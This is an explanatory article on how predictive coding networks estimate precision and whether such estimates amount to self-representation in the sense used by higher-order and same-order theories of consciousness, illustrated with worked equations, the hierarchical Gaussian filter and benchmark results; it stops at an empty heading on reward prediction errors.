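# Precision Estimates, Self-Evidencing and Self-Representation in Predictive Coding Networks

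## Predictive coding and the idea of a state that represents itself

Predictive coding is a theory of how brains perceive and a way of building artificial neural networks. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and uses the difference to correct itself. Similarly, each layer of a predictive coding network predicts the activity of the next and uses the errors to adjust itself. Because some errors are more reliable than others, many versions of the theory include an estimate of reliability, called precision, which sets how much an error counts.

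A precision estimate may be a single number, but it seems to give a system some information about how reliable its own signals are. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that such a system represents itself, while others reply that the estimate is only a statistic about signals. The disagreement bears on consciousness because one family of theories holds that self-representation separates conscious states from unconscious ones.

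### Judging a shape through fog

A woman crossing a field in thick fog sees a dark upright shape and takes it for a man. If it is a man, she expects to see a head above a pair of shoulders, because she knows roughly how men, gateposts and small trees look in bad light. Her knowledge acts as a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce a system's input. Perception has to work in the other direction, from appearances to causes, which is harder because a man and a gatepost can produce the same grey smudge. Wiese and Metzinger's *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* calls this an inverse problem and points out that prior knowledge has to help resolve the ambiguity. If she remembers a gate nearby, a gatepost becomes more likely.

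A prediction in this sense can be about the present. "There is a head above those shoulders now" is a prediction, since she can compare it with what she sees. The shape turns out to have no head. That mismatch is a prediction error, and she reduces it by changing her guess to "gatepost". She could also reduce the error by walking closer, which changes the input.

The guess "man" predicts shoulders, the shoulders predict a sloping edge, and the edge predicts a pattern of light and dark. In the predictive coding hierarchy, higher levels deal with larger and slower features than lower levels do. Predictions go down the hierarchy and errors go up. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory and its experiments, describes each level's errors as input to the level above, which uses them to reduce its own errors.

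Suppose she expects a man of 1.8 metres and the outline seems to reach 2.4. In clear air she should raise her estimate by almost the whole 60 centimetres. In thick fog, outlines blur and repeated glances at the same object give widely scattered heights, so she should raise it by only about five or ten centimetres. The error is the same size in both cases, but its precision, the inverse of its variance, is lower in fog because the measurements are more scattered. To know how much to change her height estimate, she also needs an estimate of this precision, called the expected precision.

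Wiese and Metzinger describe two ways to estimate precision. A system can compute it from the input, as the inverse of the variance in a run of samples. The estimate can also come from context, as when the woman discounts outlines as soon as she notices the fog. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of the modern theory, proposed that higher layers predict the precision of lower ones and that attention works through this mechanism. According to *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025), an error with low precision in an artificial network shrinks until it no longer affects the activity of the units or the weights between them.

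It is harder to say whether the woman's low opinion of outlines is about the fog, which is a fact about the field, or about her own vision, which is poor tonight. If it is about her vision, she has a view about one of her own representations. We can ask her which it is, but with a network we have only the precision estimate and how the network uses it.

### States that represent other states, and states that represent themselves

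A driver arrives home and remembers nothing of the last few kilometres. She must have seen the road, or she would have crashed, but in a sense she did not see it consciously. The philosopher David Armstrong used this example to ask what her seeing lacked. Higher-order theorists answer that she was not aware of seeing the road. The underlying idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* calls the Transitivity Principle, is that a mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is in some way aware of having it.

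In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness* (2007), the philosopher Uriah Kriegel sets out the usual argument that a conscious state requires a representation of that state. If a subject is completely unaware of a state, the state is unconscious, so she must be aware of any conscious state she has. Awareness of a thing involves a representation of it. The main point of dispute is the first premise, which Fred Dretske denied. On the first-order view that he and Michael Tye defended, a perception is conscious when its fine-grained content is available to guide thought and action, whether or not the subject also represents the perception itself.

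Even those who accept the argument do not think that every representation of a state makes it conscious. A patient may learn in therapy that he resents his brother, and so represent his resentment, while the resentment itself stays unconscious. Higher-order theorists therefore require an "appropriate" representation, usually one the subject does not reach by inference, and they disagree about what else makes it appropriate.

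In the standard higher-order theory, the conscious state and the state that represents it are separate, and either could occur without the other. This is a problem because someone might have the thought that they are seeing red when they are seeing nothing. David Rosenthal, the theory's best-known defender, accepts that this person would have a conscious experience, and he cites dental patients who report pain although the relevant nerve is dead. Critics suggest that these patients vividly imagine a pain, or that expecting pain produces a real one. The theory also faces a regress, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents as a dilemma. If the higher-order thought must itself be conscious, it needs a further thought about it, and so on without end. If it need not be, it is unclear how an unconscious thought could make another state conscious.

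Same-order theories deny that a conscious state and the representation of it are independent. In the strictest version they are the same state, so an experience of a tree represents both the tree and itself. No separate thought is needed to make the state conscious, and the representation cannot occur without the state it represents. Kriegel nevertheless finds a serious difficulty in this version. Naturalistic accounts of representation, very roughly, require the thing represented to cause the representation, and a state cannot cause itself.

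Kriegel's preferred version divides the state into parts. One part represents the world, another represents the first, and a real cognitive process integrates the two into a single state. He compares this state to a molecule, which can cease to exist while all its atoms survive because it depends on the bonds between them. Without the integration, the theory would differ from the higher-order theory only in what it called the conscious state. The integrated state should have causal powers that the two parts would lack if they were separate, and Kriegel takes this to make the theory testable. The state represents itself only indirectly, by representing one of its parts, much as a painting can show a cabinet by showing its front door. *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* examines a form of his view that keeps this claim.

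The parts can still fail to match because, as Vincent Picciuto objected, nothing in the structure prevents a perception of green from combining with the judgement "I am experiencing yellow". *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of Kriegel's 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the same problem using the experience of a ripe tomato. The experience attributes a certain property to the tomato and represents itself as attributing that property. These two contents normally coincide, but they may differ.

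The higher-order requirement is fairly concrete for a machine, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes the theory as seemingly "engineer-friendly" for that reason. The machine needs a state about the world, say about a red apple, and a second state representing that it is now in the first. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his co-workers have built small models of this kind. In the design described in *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, a second network takes the inner layers of a first network as its input and learns to judge what the first has learned. A same-order theorist like Kriegel would also require a process that fuses the two states into one.

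A machine that fully met the requirement would be conscious if the theory were true, but the theory is disputed. Peter Carruthers defended a higher-order theory for years but later adopted a first-order one, on which the extra state would be irrelevant to whether the machine is conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues are sympathetic to higher-order theories, but they also expect consciousness to depend on continual learning and a rich social environment. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) treats features drawn from such theories as indicators that inform one's degree of belief that a system is conscious, an approach that seems sensible. How much a self-representing state should change that belief depends on how much one trusts the theory behind it.

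### What a precision estimate could be about

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, content and correctness condition. The vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, such as ink on a map or a number in a register. The content is what the vehicle represents the world as being like, and the correctness condition is what must be true for the representation to be accurate. For example, a pencilled cross on a map is a vehicle. Its content might be that there is a well at that spot, and it is then correct if there is a well there. If the cross instead meant that the mapmaker had once camped there, a missing well would not make it wrong. So identifying the vehicle does not settle its content, and a good way to pin down a proposed content is to ask when the vehicle would be in error.

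A quantity such as precision allows four readings.

1. It is a second-order statistic, a number that describes the spread of other numbers, and nothing in the system represents it.
2. It is a first-order representation: a state of the system represents how noisy the world is.
3. It is a metarepresentation: a state represents how reliable another representation of the same system is.
4. It belongs to a reflexive state, one that represents itself as part of its own content.

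A greenhouse thermometer shows a single number, the temperature, and its readings scatter with a standard deviation of half a degree. Their variance is therefore 0.25, and their precision, the inverse of the variance, is 4. A gardener could calculate this precision from a record of the readings, but nothing in the thermometer represents it, so the thermometer cannot be wrong about it. Any set of scattered numbers has a precision in this sense, including last year's rainfall figures.

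We can add a chip to the thermometer that computes the scatter of the last sixty readings and displays it as an error bar, such as 20.0 ± 0.5. The error bar is a vehicle, but its content is still open. On one morning, draughts from open doors move the air temperature up and down by half a degree, and the sensor follows it perfectly. On another, the air is still, but a corroded sensor jitters by half a degree around the true value. The bar shows ±0.5 both times. If its content is that the air temperature fluctuates by about half a degree, it is correct only on the first morning. If its content is that the reading is off by about half a degree, it is correct only on the second. The chip does the same computation on both mornings, so we cannot tell from the computation alone which content is right.

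The metarepresentational reading also requires a state to "represent representations as representations", in the psychologist Josef Perner's words. A circuit that measured the jitter in the thermometer's sensor voltage might register it only as a voltage, even though that voltage carries information about the temperature. Cleeremans and colleagues illustrate the requirement with three neurons. Neuron B responds to neuron A and can count as representing A's activity, but it takes neuron C to represent the fact that B represents A. They add that any layer of a neural network redescribes the layers below it, so one layer's sensitivity to another is far too common to count as metarepresentation. For the thermometer to meet the requirement, the bar would have to stand for the relation between the reading and the air, which is the relation that can be accurate or inaccurate.

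A reflexive error bar would need content that also covers the bar itself, such as "this display, bar included, can be trusted". Suppose that on a third morning the sensor is off by about half a degree, but the chip is faulty and produces bars anywhere between 0.1 and 3. It happens to show 0.5. The bar is correct as a metarepresentation of the reading, but it would be incorrect if it meant that the whole display can be trusted, because the bar itself is unreliable.

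On Kriegel's looser version of self-representation, a number and its error bar would qualify if the bar represented the number and some process had properly integrated the two. Predictive coding networks combine an error with its precision by multiplying them, but Kriegel asks for a single state that encompasses both contents, and the product seems to lose them. An error of 4 with a precision of 0.5 gives the same product as an error of 2 with a precision of 1, so the product alone does not determine which pair it came from.

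The last three readings all go beyond the bare statistic, since each requires a vehicle, a content and a way of being wrong. They are not successively stronger versions of one claim, because the first-order and metarepresentational readings are competing accounts of the same vehicle, and evidence for one is often evidence against the other. The statistic exists whichever reading is true, so showing that a network's errors have a measurable precision does not support any of the three.

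Some predictive coding networks do not even have a plausible vehicle for representing the spread of their errors. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) surveys networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, and the basic form it describes uses a fixed precision for each layer. The memory model in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, which learns from images of handwritten digits, sets the noise in the image layer to a constant. All errors in that layer therefore count equally however the images vary, and the constant does not respond to the errors' spread. Other variants in the survey replace the fixed precision with a learned matrix of connection strengths. These strengths change as the errors change, so they are at least a candidate representation.

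## How a predictive coding network estimates and uses precision

A connection strength can track the spread of a network's errors only if a rule updates it as the errors change. In predictive coding networks, this rule comes from the same energy as the other rules. The energy is a number that the network lowers by adjusting its activities, its weights and, in some versions, its variances.

### The energy and its updates

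Take a network with one unit in each layer. Layer 0 holds the input, and every other layer predicts the one beneath it. Let xₗ be the activity of layer l, and wₗ the weight through which layer l+1 predicts it. The prediction error in layer l is

eₗ = xₗ − wₗxₗ₊₁

The generative model treats each error as a random draw from a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero with variance vₗ. Such a curve gives an error e the probability density exp(−e²/2v) / √(2πv). The negative logarithm of this is ½(e²/v + ln v) plus a constant. The model also assumes that the noise in one layer is independent of the noise in the others, so the densities multiply and their logarithms add. The energy of the whole network is therefore

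E = ½ × [(e₀²/v₀ + ln v₀) + (e₁²/v₁ + ln v₁) + …] + constant

E weights each squared error by its precision, 1/v, and adds a log-variance term for each layer. No layer predicts the top one, so the model gives it a fixed expected value, the prior mean. *Predictive Coding* shows that E is the free energy of a network that settles on a single best guess about each hidden cause and ignores how uncertain that guess is.

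To lower E, we differentiate it with respect to each adjustable quantity and move that quantity against the slope. For activities and weights this gives

xₗ changes in proportion to wₗ₋₁eₗ₋₁/vₗ₋₁ − eₗ/vₗ

wₗ changes in proportion to (eₗ/vₗ) × xₗ₊₁

The first rule has two terms. One moves the activity towards the value that would best predict the layer below, and the other moves it towards the value that the layer above predicts. Each term is an error times its precision. The activities usually settle while the weights stay fixed, and then the weights change by one small step.

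Suppose the prior mean is 10 with variance 4, the observation is 14, and the weight is 1. If the sensory variance is 1, the activity x comes to rest where the two pulls cancel:

(14 − x)/1 = (x − 10)/4, so x = 13.2

If the sensory variance is 16, the weighted errors balance when (14 − x)/16 = (x − 10)/4, which gives x = 10.8. The guess moves 0.8 from the prior mean, compared with 3.2 in the other case, even though the observation is the same. Likewise, the woman in the fog should move her height estimate less than she would in clear air.

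When the prediction is a nonlinear function, its slope also affects the estimate. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, imagines an animal that judges the size of a food item from the light it reflects, which grows with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 and receives a light intensity of 2, and both variances are 1. Although the variances are equal, the network settles at about 1.6, much closer to the 1.4 that the light alone indicates than to the expected 3. This is because a small change in size makes a large change in light, and the update multiplies the sensory error by that slope.

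Bogacz also shows how a circuit could store the variance as the strength of a connection. An error unit receives the raw difference between activity and prediction, and inhibits itself through a connection whose strength, v, is the variance. The unit's activity stops changing when v times that activity equals the raw difference, so a difference of 4 and a v of 16 leave it at 0.25. This activity is the precision-weighted error, although no part of the circuit computes a precision.

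The process described so far does not give the posterior precision, which determines the width of the final belief. In the linear example, the posterior precision is the sum of the prior precision and the sensory precision, which is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 with the good sensor and 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 with the bad one. Because the observation is not part of that sum, a reading of 1,000 would move the guess a long way but leave the network exactly as confident as a reading of 14 did. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) gives the more general result that in a linear Gaussian model, the best variance for a belief does not depend on the belief's mean.

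### Learning the variance from the errors

The variance has an update of its own, which again follows from differentiating E:

vₗ changes in proportion to ½(eₗ²/vₗ² − 1/vₗ)

Averaged over many inputs, this change is zero when vₗ equals the mean squared error, because the mean of eₗ²/vₗ² then equals 1/vₗ. For example, the errors 2, −2, 4 and −4 have squares of 4, 4, 16 and 16, which average 10, so the variance settles at 10 and the precision at 0.1. The average energy of these four errors, leaving out the constant, is lower at this variance than at half or double it: 1.80 when vₗ is 5, 1.65 when it is 10, and 1.75 when it is 20.

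The log-variance term stops v from growing without limit. If E contained only the squared errors divided by their variances, the network could bring E close to zero by making v very large, which would treat all its errors as unreliable. Because the logarithm also rises with v, a larger v reduces the weighted errors but increases the log-variance term, and the two effects balance when v equals the mean squared error.

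*Predictive Coding* gives the same condition in another form, in which the precision equals the variance of the precision-weighted errors. The weighted errors here are 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.4, and their mean square is 0.1, which equals the precision. One line of algebra in that review has the variance where the precision should be, so Bogacz's derivation is safer to follow.

A mean squared error can include systematic prediction errors as well as noise. If badly trained weights made every prediction too low by 3, the four residuals would become 5, 1, 7 and −1, with a mean square of 19. Of this, 10 is scatter and 9 is the square of the constant error, and the update does not separate the two. A low learned precision may therefore mean that the input is noisy or that the network predicts it badly.

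There is also a bias towards underestimating the noise, because the network measures a sensory error after the guess has moved towards the observation. With a sensory variance of 16 and an observation of 14, the guess moves from 10 to 10.8, so the remaining error is 3.2 instead of 4. If the true variances are 4 for the hidden cause and 16 for the sensor, and the network keeps the first fixed while it learns the second, the update rules lower its estimate of the sensor's variance from 16 to about 10.5. If the sensor's true variance is 1, the estimate shrinks towards zero. Adding the variance of the belief to each squared error would correct the bias, but a network that keeps only its best guess does not represent that variance. Friston's original model imposed a minimum of 1 on the estimated variance, which prevents this collapse. Bogacz gives a different reason for the minimum, which is that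 the error units settle very slowly, or never, when the variance is close to zero.

In a layer with many units, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each unit's error and how the errors of different units vary together. The updates keep the same form, with the inverse of this matrix in place of 1/v. Bogacz points out that this is awkward for a brain, because changing one connection would require information about all the others. He adds an inhibitory unit for each error unit so that every connection can change using only local signals.

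### Precision as a setting, a parameter and a belief

"Precision" sometimes refers to a fixed number, chosen before the network sees any input, that weights the errors but does not estimate anything. *Predictive Coding* suggests that evolution may have fixed some precisions, for instance by making signals of hunger and pain so precise that an animal cannot learn to ignore them. Designers can also use a precision setting to turn off the influence of an input. In *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, the network replays a stored image with the errors of its input layer set to zero. This is equivalent to giving the input zero precision, so only the top layer determines what the network reconstructs.

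The variance that settles at the mean squared error is a slowly learned parameter. Bogacz describes it as part of the network's long-term knowledge, which changes a little after each input. Because it averages over all the inputs the network has received, it cannot track conditions that change from one moment to the next. If the sensory variance is 1 on clear days and 16 on foggy ones, and the two are equally common, a network that slowly learns the average variance will settle at 8.5. For an observation of 14, it will then estimate 11.3 in either weather, when the correct estimate is 13.2 on clear days and 10.8 on foggy ones.

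To do better, the network has to infer the current precision as another hidden quantity, updating its belief with every input. That belief can be more or less certain, so it has a precision of its own. The hierarchical Gaussian filter works this way.

Researchers also disagree about what a precision estimate should track. *Predictive Coding* describes a tension between treating precision as an objective measure of the variance in the data and treating it as a general-purpose control like attention, which amplifies signals that matter for the task. A gain that follows the task need not equal the inverse of any variance, and when it doesn't, the derivation above doesn't determine its correct value.

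### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

Christoph Mathys and his co-workers introduced the hierarchical Gaussian filter in 2011 as a model of how people learn in a changing world. Suppose someone reads a river gauge every morning. A reading far above yesterday's may mean that the river has risen or that the gauge is inaccurate. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on the river's volatility, which is how much its level normally changes in a day. Volatility can also change, for example when the rainy season starts.

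*The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Weber, Waade et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways a higher level can affect a lower one. In value coupling, the higher level predicts the lower level's value, as in ordinary predictive coding. In volatility coupling, it determines how much the lower level's value is likely to change. For example, the river's height takes a random step each day with variance exp(κz + ω), where z is the hidden state one level up, κ is the strength of the coupling and ω sets a constant background volatility. The exponential keeps the variance positive for any z.

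Each morning, the filter predicts the day's level. The variance of this prediction is the variance of yesterday's estimate plus the variance of a day's step. If those are 3 and 1, the prediction has variance 4. If its mean is 10 and a gauge with variance 1 reads 14, the filter combines the prediction and the reading as before, giving a new estimate of 13.2 with variance 0.8.

The filter then computes a second error, which concerns the predicted variance:

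volatility error = (variance of the new belief + squared change in the estimate) / predicted variance − 1

If the filter has the volatility right, the first part averages 1 and the error averages 0. A positive error means that the level moved more than the filter expected, and a negative one that it moved less. Including the variance of the new belief avoids the bias that troubles a network which keeps only its best guess. Three mornings that all start from the prediction of 10 with variance 4 give these results:

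| Reading | Gauge variance | New estimate | Variance of new belief | Volatility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 13.2 | 0.8 | +1.76 |
| 11 | 1 | 10.8 | 0.8 | −0.64 |
| 14 | 16 | 10.8 | 3.2 | −0.04 |

A reading of 14 on a reliable gauge is evidence that the river has become more changeable, but the same reading on a noisy gauge is almost no evidence, because the noise explains it.

The higher level changes its estimate of z in proportion to the volatility error. Suppose it starts from an estimate of 0 with precision 1, with κ = 1 and ω = 0. After the reading of 14 on the good gauge, its estimate rises to 0.24, which increases the variance of a day's step from 1 to about 1.27. The filter's prediction for the next morning is less certain, so the next reading gets a weight of about 67 per cent instead of 64. One surprise changes the weight only slightly, but several in a row make the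 filter learn considerably faster.

These update equations are approximations, and they can fail. A reading of 21 on the good gauge would give the higher level's own belief a negative precision, which has no meaning. *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering* (2026) develops updates for this part of the filter. It also notes that linear value coupling never has this problem, because its precision update adds two positive numbers.

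Weber and colleagues distinguish volatility from two other sources of uncertainty, sensory noise and the learner's limited knowledge so far, and they show that the filter can also infer the noise. In one simulation, an agent tracked a hidden quantity through two cues, such as a sight and a sound, whose noise levels jumped at different times. It detected the jumps and relied more on the less noisy cue, and its overall confidence fell when both were noisy. This test was fairly easy because the agent's model had the same structure as the process that generated the data. In another simulation, the agent saw only yes-or-no outcomes whose true probability stayed at about one half. It tended to mistake the randomness for volatility and infer a probability that kept changing. Psychiatric researchers fit the filter to people's choices because such mistakes may differ from person to person.

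In the filter, a lower level sends up both its errors and the precision of its prediction, and the higher level uses both to revise its belief. In standard predictive coding, only errors travel up.

### What built networks do

Most predictive coding networks that researchers have built for machine learning fix the precision to the identity matrix instead of estimating it. This gives every error a variance of 1 and treats the errors as uncorrelated. The log-variance terms are then constant and drop out, so the energy is half the sum of the squared errors. The memory model that learns from handwritten digits, for example, uses the identity matrix in all three of its layers.

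Unweighted errors seem to be part of why these networks have been hard to make deep. Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, measured the energy in each layer during training and found that the layers near the output held orders of magnitude more of it than the early layers. The early layers therefore received almost no signal to learn from. The energy was spread more evenly in networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, which carries an error signal backwards from the output through the whole network.

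Their remedy was to vary the precision over time and between layers. In the "spiking" schedule, a layer's precision jumps to the inverse of the step size for activities when the error from the output first reaches that layer, and is 1 at all other times. With a typical step size of 0.05, the precision jumps to 20, which cancels the small step and lets the error through at full strength. In the "decaying" schedule, the precision starts high when the error arrives and then falls exponentially. The researchers wrote both schedules by hand, and the errors have no influence on the precision, so it is still a setting in the sense above rather than an estimate.

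Qi and colleagues tested the schedules on standard sets of small photographs, averaging five runs. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, ordinary predictive coding reached 72.8 per cent accuracy, the spiking schedule 78.1 and the decaying schedule 84.9. Backpropagation reached 92.2. But in a seven-layer network, both schedules did worse than ordinary predictive coding. The larger gains came from combining them with a new weight rule, which compares each layer's final activity with the prediction it received at the start. In the ten-layer network, that rule reached 87.3 per cent alone and 92.1 with the spiking schedule. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the spiking schedule alone scored 18.4 per cent in a fifteen-layer network, while ordinary predictive coding scored 23.0. Combined with the new weight rule and a modified form of normalisation, the schedule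 scored 53.0, and backpropagation scored 53.2. Precision weighting helped when combined with these other changes, but its effect alone was inconsistent.

In *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) built deep networks in which every unit has its own inferred precision. Each unit is a node of a hierarchical Gaussian filter, and the layers are value-coupled. The filter's equations give the new beliefs directly, so the network needs one sweep per input, while the ordinary predictive coding networks in their comparison needed 20 steps. The researchers trained the networks on 60,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested them on another 10,000. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, averaged over three random seeds.

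| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Backpropagation | Ordinary predictive coding | Gaussian filter network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 128 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 87.4 | 59.3 | 86.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 88.2 | 71.6 | 87.3 |
| 8 | 128 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Unlike ordinary predictive coding, the filter network does not collapse at eight layers, although backpropagation is still slightly better at that depth. For every method, the researchers chose the learning rate that scored best on the test images, which makes all the results look a little better than they should. The filter network also needed fewer passes through the data. This may be partly because it updated its weights after every image, while the other two updated theirs after every 64. But it also learned faster and made fewer errors in a separate test where all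 the networks learned from one image at a time. It did better, too, when there were few training images and when the researchers kept reshuffling the labels of half the classes.

In these main benchmarks, Baskakovs and colleagues switched off precision learning through volatility coupling. The units still had precisions, which scaled the changes in beliefs and weights, but the networks lacked the higher-level state that receives the volatility error. The researchers point out that without this state, the precision update does not depend on the prediction errors.

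If the river's daily step and the gauge each have a variance of 1, and the predicted variance starts at 4, the variance of the belief is 0.80 after the first reading, 0.64 after the second, and 0.62 from the third on. We can calculate these variances before taking any readings. If the readings start to jump wildly, the estimate of the river's level will jump with them, but the variance of the belief will not change. In the same way, the precisions in a purely value-coupled network build up to a fixed point that depends on the network's structure and not on how well it predicts.

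If the function linking two layers is curved, the precision update gains a term containing the error. That term is zero in the networks here, because their function is made of two straight pieces. Errors also train the weights, which appear in the precision update, so they affect precision slowly and indirectly over training. But no error, or run of errors, directly lowers the precision of such a network's beliefs. If the researchers also kept volatility coupling off in the test with reshuffled labels, as their description suggests, the network's success there is unlikely to have come from detecting the change.

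The researchers did use volatility states in a smaller experiment, in which networks had to separate two classes of points arranged in a four-armed spiral. They compared filter networks with volatility states, filter networks with fixed precision and networks trained by backpropagation, at depths of 6 and 16 layers and with ten random seeds each. At 6 layers, both kinds of filter network solved the task within 20 passes through the data. At 16 layers, the fixed-precision version did better, even though the volatility states had made the precision-weighted errors more stable. The volatility states did worse because expected precision rose by several orders of magnitude, and by very different amounts in different layers, which created a new imbalance between the layers. A weight rule designed to compensate for these differences helped only partly, and the researchers regard finding a rule that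 suits changing precisions as the main next step.

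## Whether a precision estimate is about the world or the system's own signals

A network that learns a variance computes it from its own prediction errors and uses it to weight later errors, which suggests that the variance is about the network's own signals. But prediction errors usually have causes outside the network, and the variance might be about those causes instead.

### One variance with four possible sources

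Suppose a predictive coding network receives a river gauge reading every morning and always predicts 10. On four mornings its errors are 2, −2, 4 and −4. If errors of this size continue, the learned variance settles at 10, as in the earlier example, and the precision at 0.1. Any of the following could produce these errors.

1. The scene is noisy. Passing boats make the water at the gauge rise and fall, although the river's overall level stays at 10.
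2. The sensor is faulty. The water is still at 10, but the gauge has corroded and its readings jitter.
3. There is noise inside the network. The water is at 10 and the gauge reads 10, but a random disturbance alters the value on its way to the unit that computes the error.
4. The model is bad. A dam upstream releases water on a four-day schedule, so the level really is 12, 8, 14 and 6. The network has not learned the schedule.

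The rule that updates the variance receives only the squared errors, so it gives 10 in all four cases. An engineer who saw only this number could not tell whether to look for boats, replace the gauge, repair the network or train it on the dam's timetable.

The faulty gauge is hard to classify. If it stands on a post in the river, its faults seem to be facts about the world, but if it is part of a robot, they are facts about the system. Even then, a state about the gauge could be a first-order representation, because first-order representations can be about the system's own body. The state would be a metarepresentation only if it represented the gauge's readings as accurate or inaccurate.

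### The argument that the estimate is about the system's signals

The argument has four premises.

1. Precision is the inverse variance of prediction errors.
2. Prediction errors are internal signals that depend on the system's own predictions.
3. A state is about whatever has to be the case for its use to succeed.
4. Weighting errors by a precision estimate succeeds only if the estimate matches the errors' reliability.

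It would follow that the estimate is about the reliability of the system's own signals.

The agreed definition of precision only identifies the numbers used to calculate it. A digital thermometer computes a patient's temperature from the electrical resistance of a small component, but its display is about the patient, not the component. Similarly, a network could represent how rough the river is by computing a variance from its errors.

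Errors also depend on the system's predictions. A network that knew the dam's schedule would have no errors on the same four mornings, so the variance of 10 is not a property of the river alone. However, the network's estimate of the river's level also depends on its errors and predictions, and that estimate is about the river if it is about anything. Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue similarly in *Comparative Metacognition* that one process in the mind can control another, or monitor its output, without representing it. Attention changes how perception works, for example, but nobody takes attention to be a thought about perception. The brain also monitors percepts outside the focus of attention to find any that matter. They hold that this process responds to what the percepts represent in the world, and that nothing in it is about the percepts themselves.

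Some theories of content would still favour the view that the learned variance is about the spread of the errors. On the informational theories that Artiga and Sebastián examine in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence on. The learned variance depends more closely on the spread of the errors than on boats, gauges or dams, because the errors occur whichever of these causes them. But by the same reasoning, almost every state would represent its nearest cause.

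Artiga and Sebastián illustrate a related difficulty with a predator that avoids honeybees and also drone flies, which are harmless but look like bees. If a bee and a drone fly are equally likely to trigger the predator's avoidance state, and 60 per cent of these insects are drone flies, then a drone fly usually triggers it. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state still represents bees or something dangerous, since otherwise it would be a mystery why the predator refuses a harmless meal. People can think about bees, and not just about things that look like them, which counts against saying that the state represents only a bee-like appearance. If this is right, the variance's close correlation with the errors does not show what the variance is about, and we also have to consider what the network does with it.

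### When the weighting succeeds

The third premise, which ties content to successful use, comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that derive content from function. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, set out Ruth Millikan's version. A sender produces a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Natural selection, learning or deliberate design has shaped both to bring about an effect that depends on a state of the world the receiver cannot observe. If the receiver does better by acting on the signal than by ignoring it, some relation between the signal and that state must explain the improvement. This relation gives the signal its descriptive content. The signal also has directive content, the effect it should help to bring about.

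In a reply to critics of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021) defends a related view, that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

In the river network, the receiver is the part that multiplies errors by their precision, and it succeeds when the network estimates the river's level well. Success depends on many conditions, including a steady power supply, but the precision estimate is not about the power supply. The relevant condition has to explain why this particular precision value works when it does. According to the fourth premise, that condition is that the estimate matches the errors' reliability. If reliability just means inverse variance, the estimate has to match the inverse of the errors' actual variance.

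The four river cases are a problem for this proposal, because the estimate matches the errors' variance in all of them. With a precision of 0.1, an error of 4 counts as only 0.4, so the network's guess stays close to 10 when it receives a value of 14, unless its prior expectation is very weak. That guess is good if the gauge is faulty or noise has altered the value on its way in, since the river is really at 10, but bad if the dam has raised the river to 14. In the dam case, the low precision also slows learning, because each error changes the weights a tenth as much as it would with a precision of 1. With the boats, staying close to 10 is right if the task is to estimate the river's overall level, but wrong if it is to estimate the height of the water at the gauge.

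Noise inside the network can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the gauge correctly reads 10 every morning, but noise makes the predictions 8, 12, 6 and 14. The errors are again 2, −2, 4 and −4. A low precision now keeps the guess close to a bad prediction, when the network should follow the reading.

The argument therefore uses "reliability" in two senses. In the definition of precision, an error is unreliable if it comes from a widely scattered set. But the weighting improves the guess only when the scatter comes from something that makes the value the network receives differ from the level it has to estimate. Errors caused by the dam are scattered but not unreliable in this second sense.

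The table compares some possible contents for the variance of 10, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.2. "The level" means the river's overall level on that day.

| | Boats | Faulty gauge | Noise on the way in | Unlearned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge's readings are typically 3.2 away from the level | true | true | false | false |
| The values the network receives are typically 3.2 away from the level | true | true | true | false |
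| The network's predictions are typically 3.2 away from the values it receives | true | true | true | true |
| A low precision improves the guess about the level | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first content is about the river and the gauge, so it is first-order. The third is about the network's predictions and follows most directly from how the network computes the variance. But it is true in every case, so it cannot explain why the weighting succeeds in some cases and fails in another. The second is about the values that reach the network, and it is true exactly when the weighting helps. On a theory that derives content from success, the second is therefore the best candidate, which supports the view that a precision estimate is about the system's own signals.

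This result depends on a single column. If the network had no internal noise, the first two contents would always be true or false together, and success would give no reason to choose between them. Brains have a lot of internal noise because neurons fire irregularly. A network on digital hardware reproduces its values almost exactly unless its designers add noise, so the case for the second content is weaker for most artificial networks than for brains.

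### Reward prediction errors

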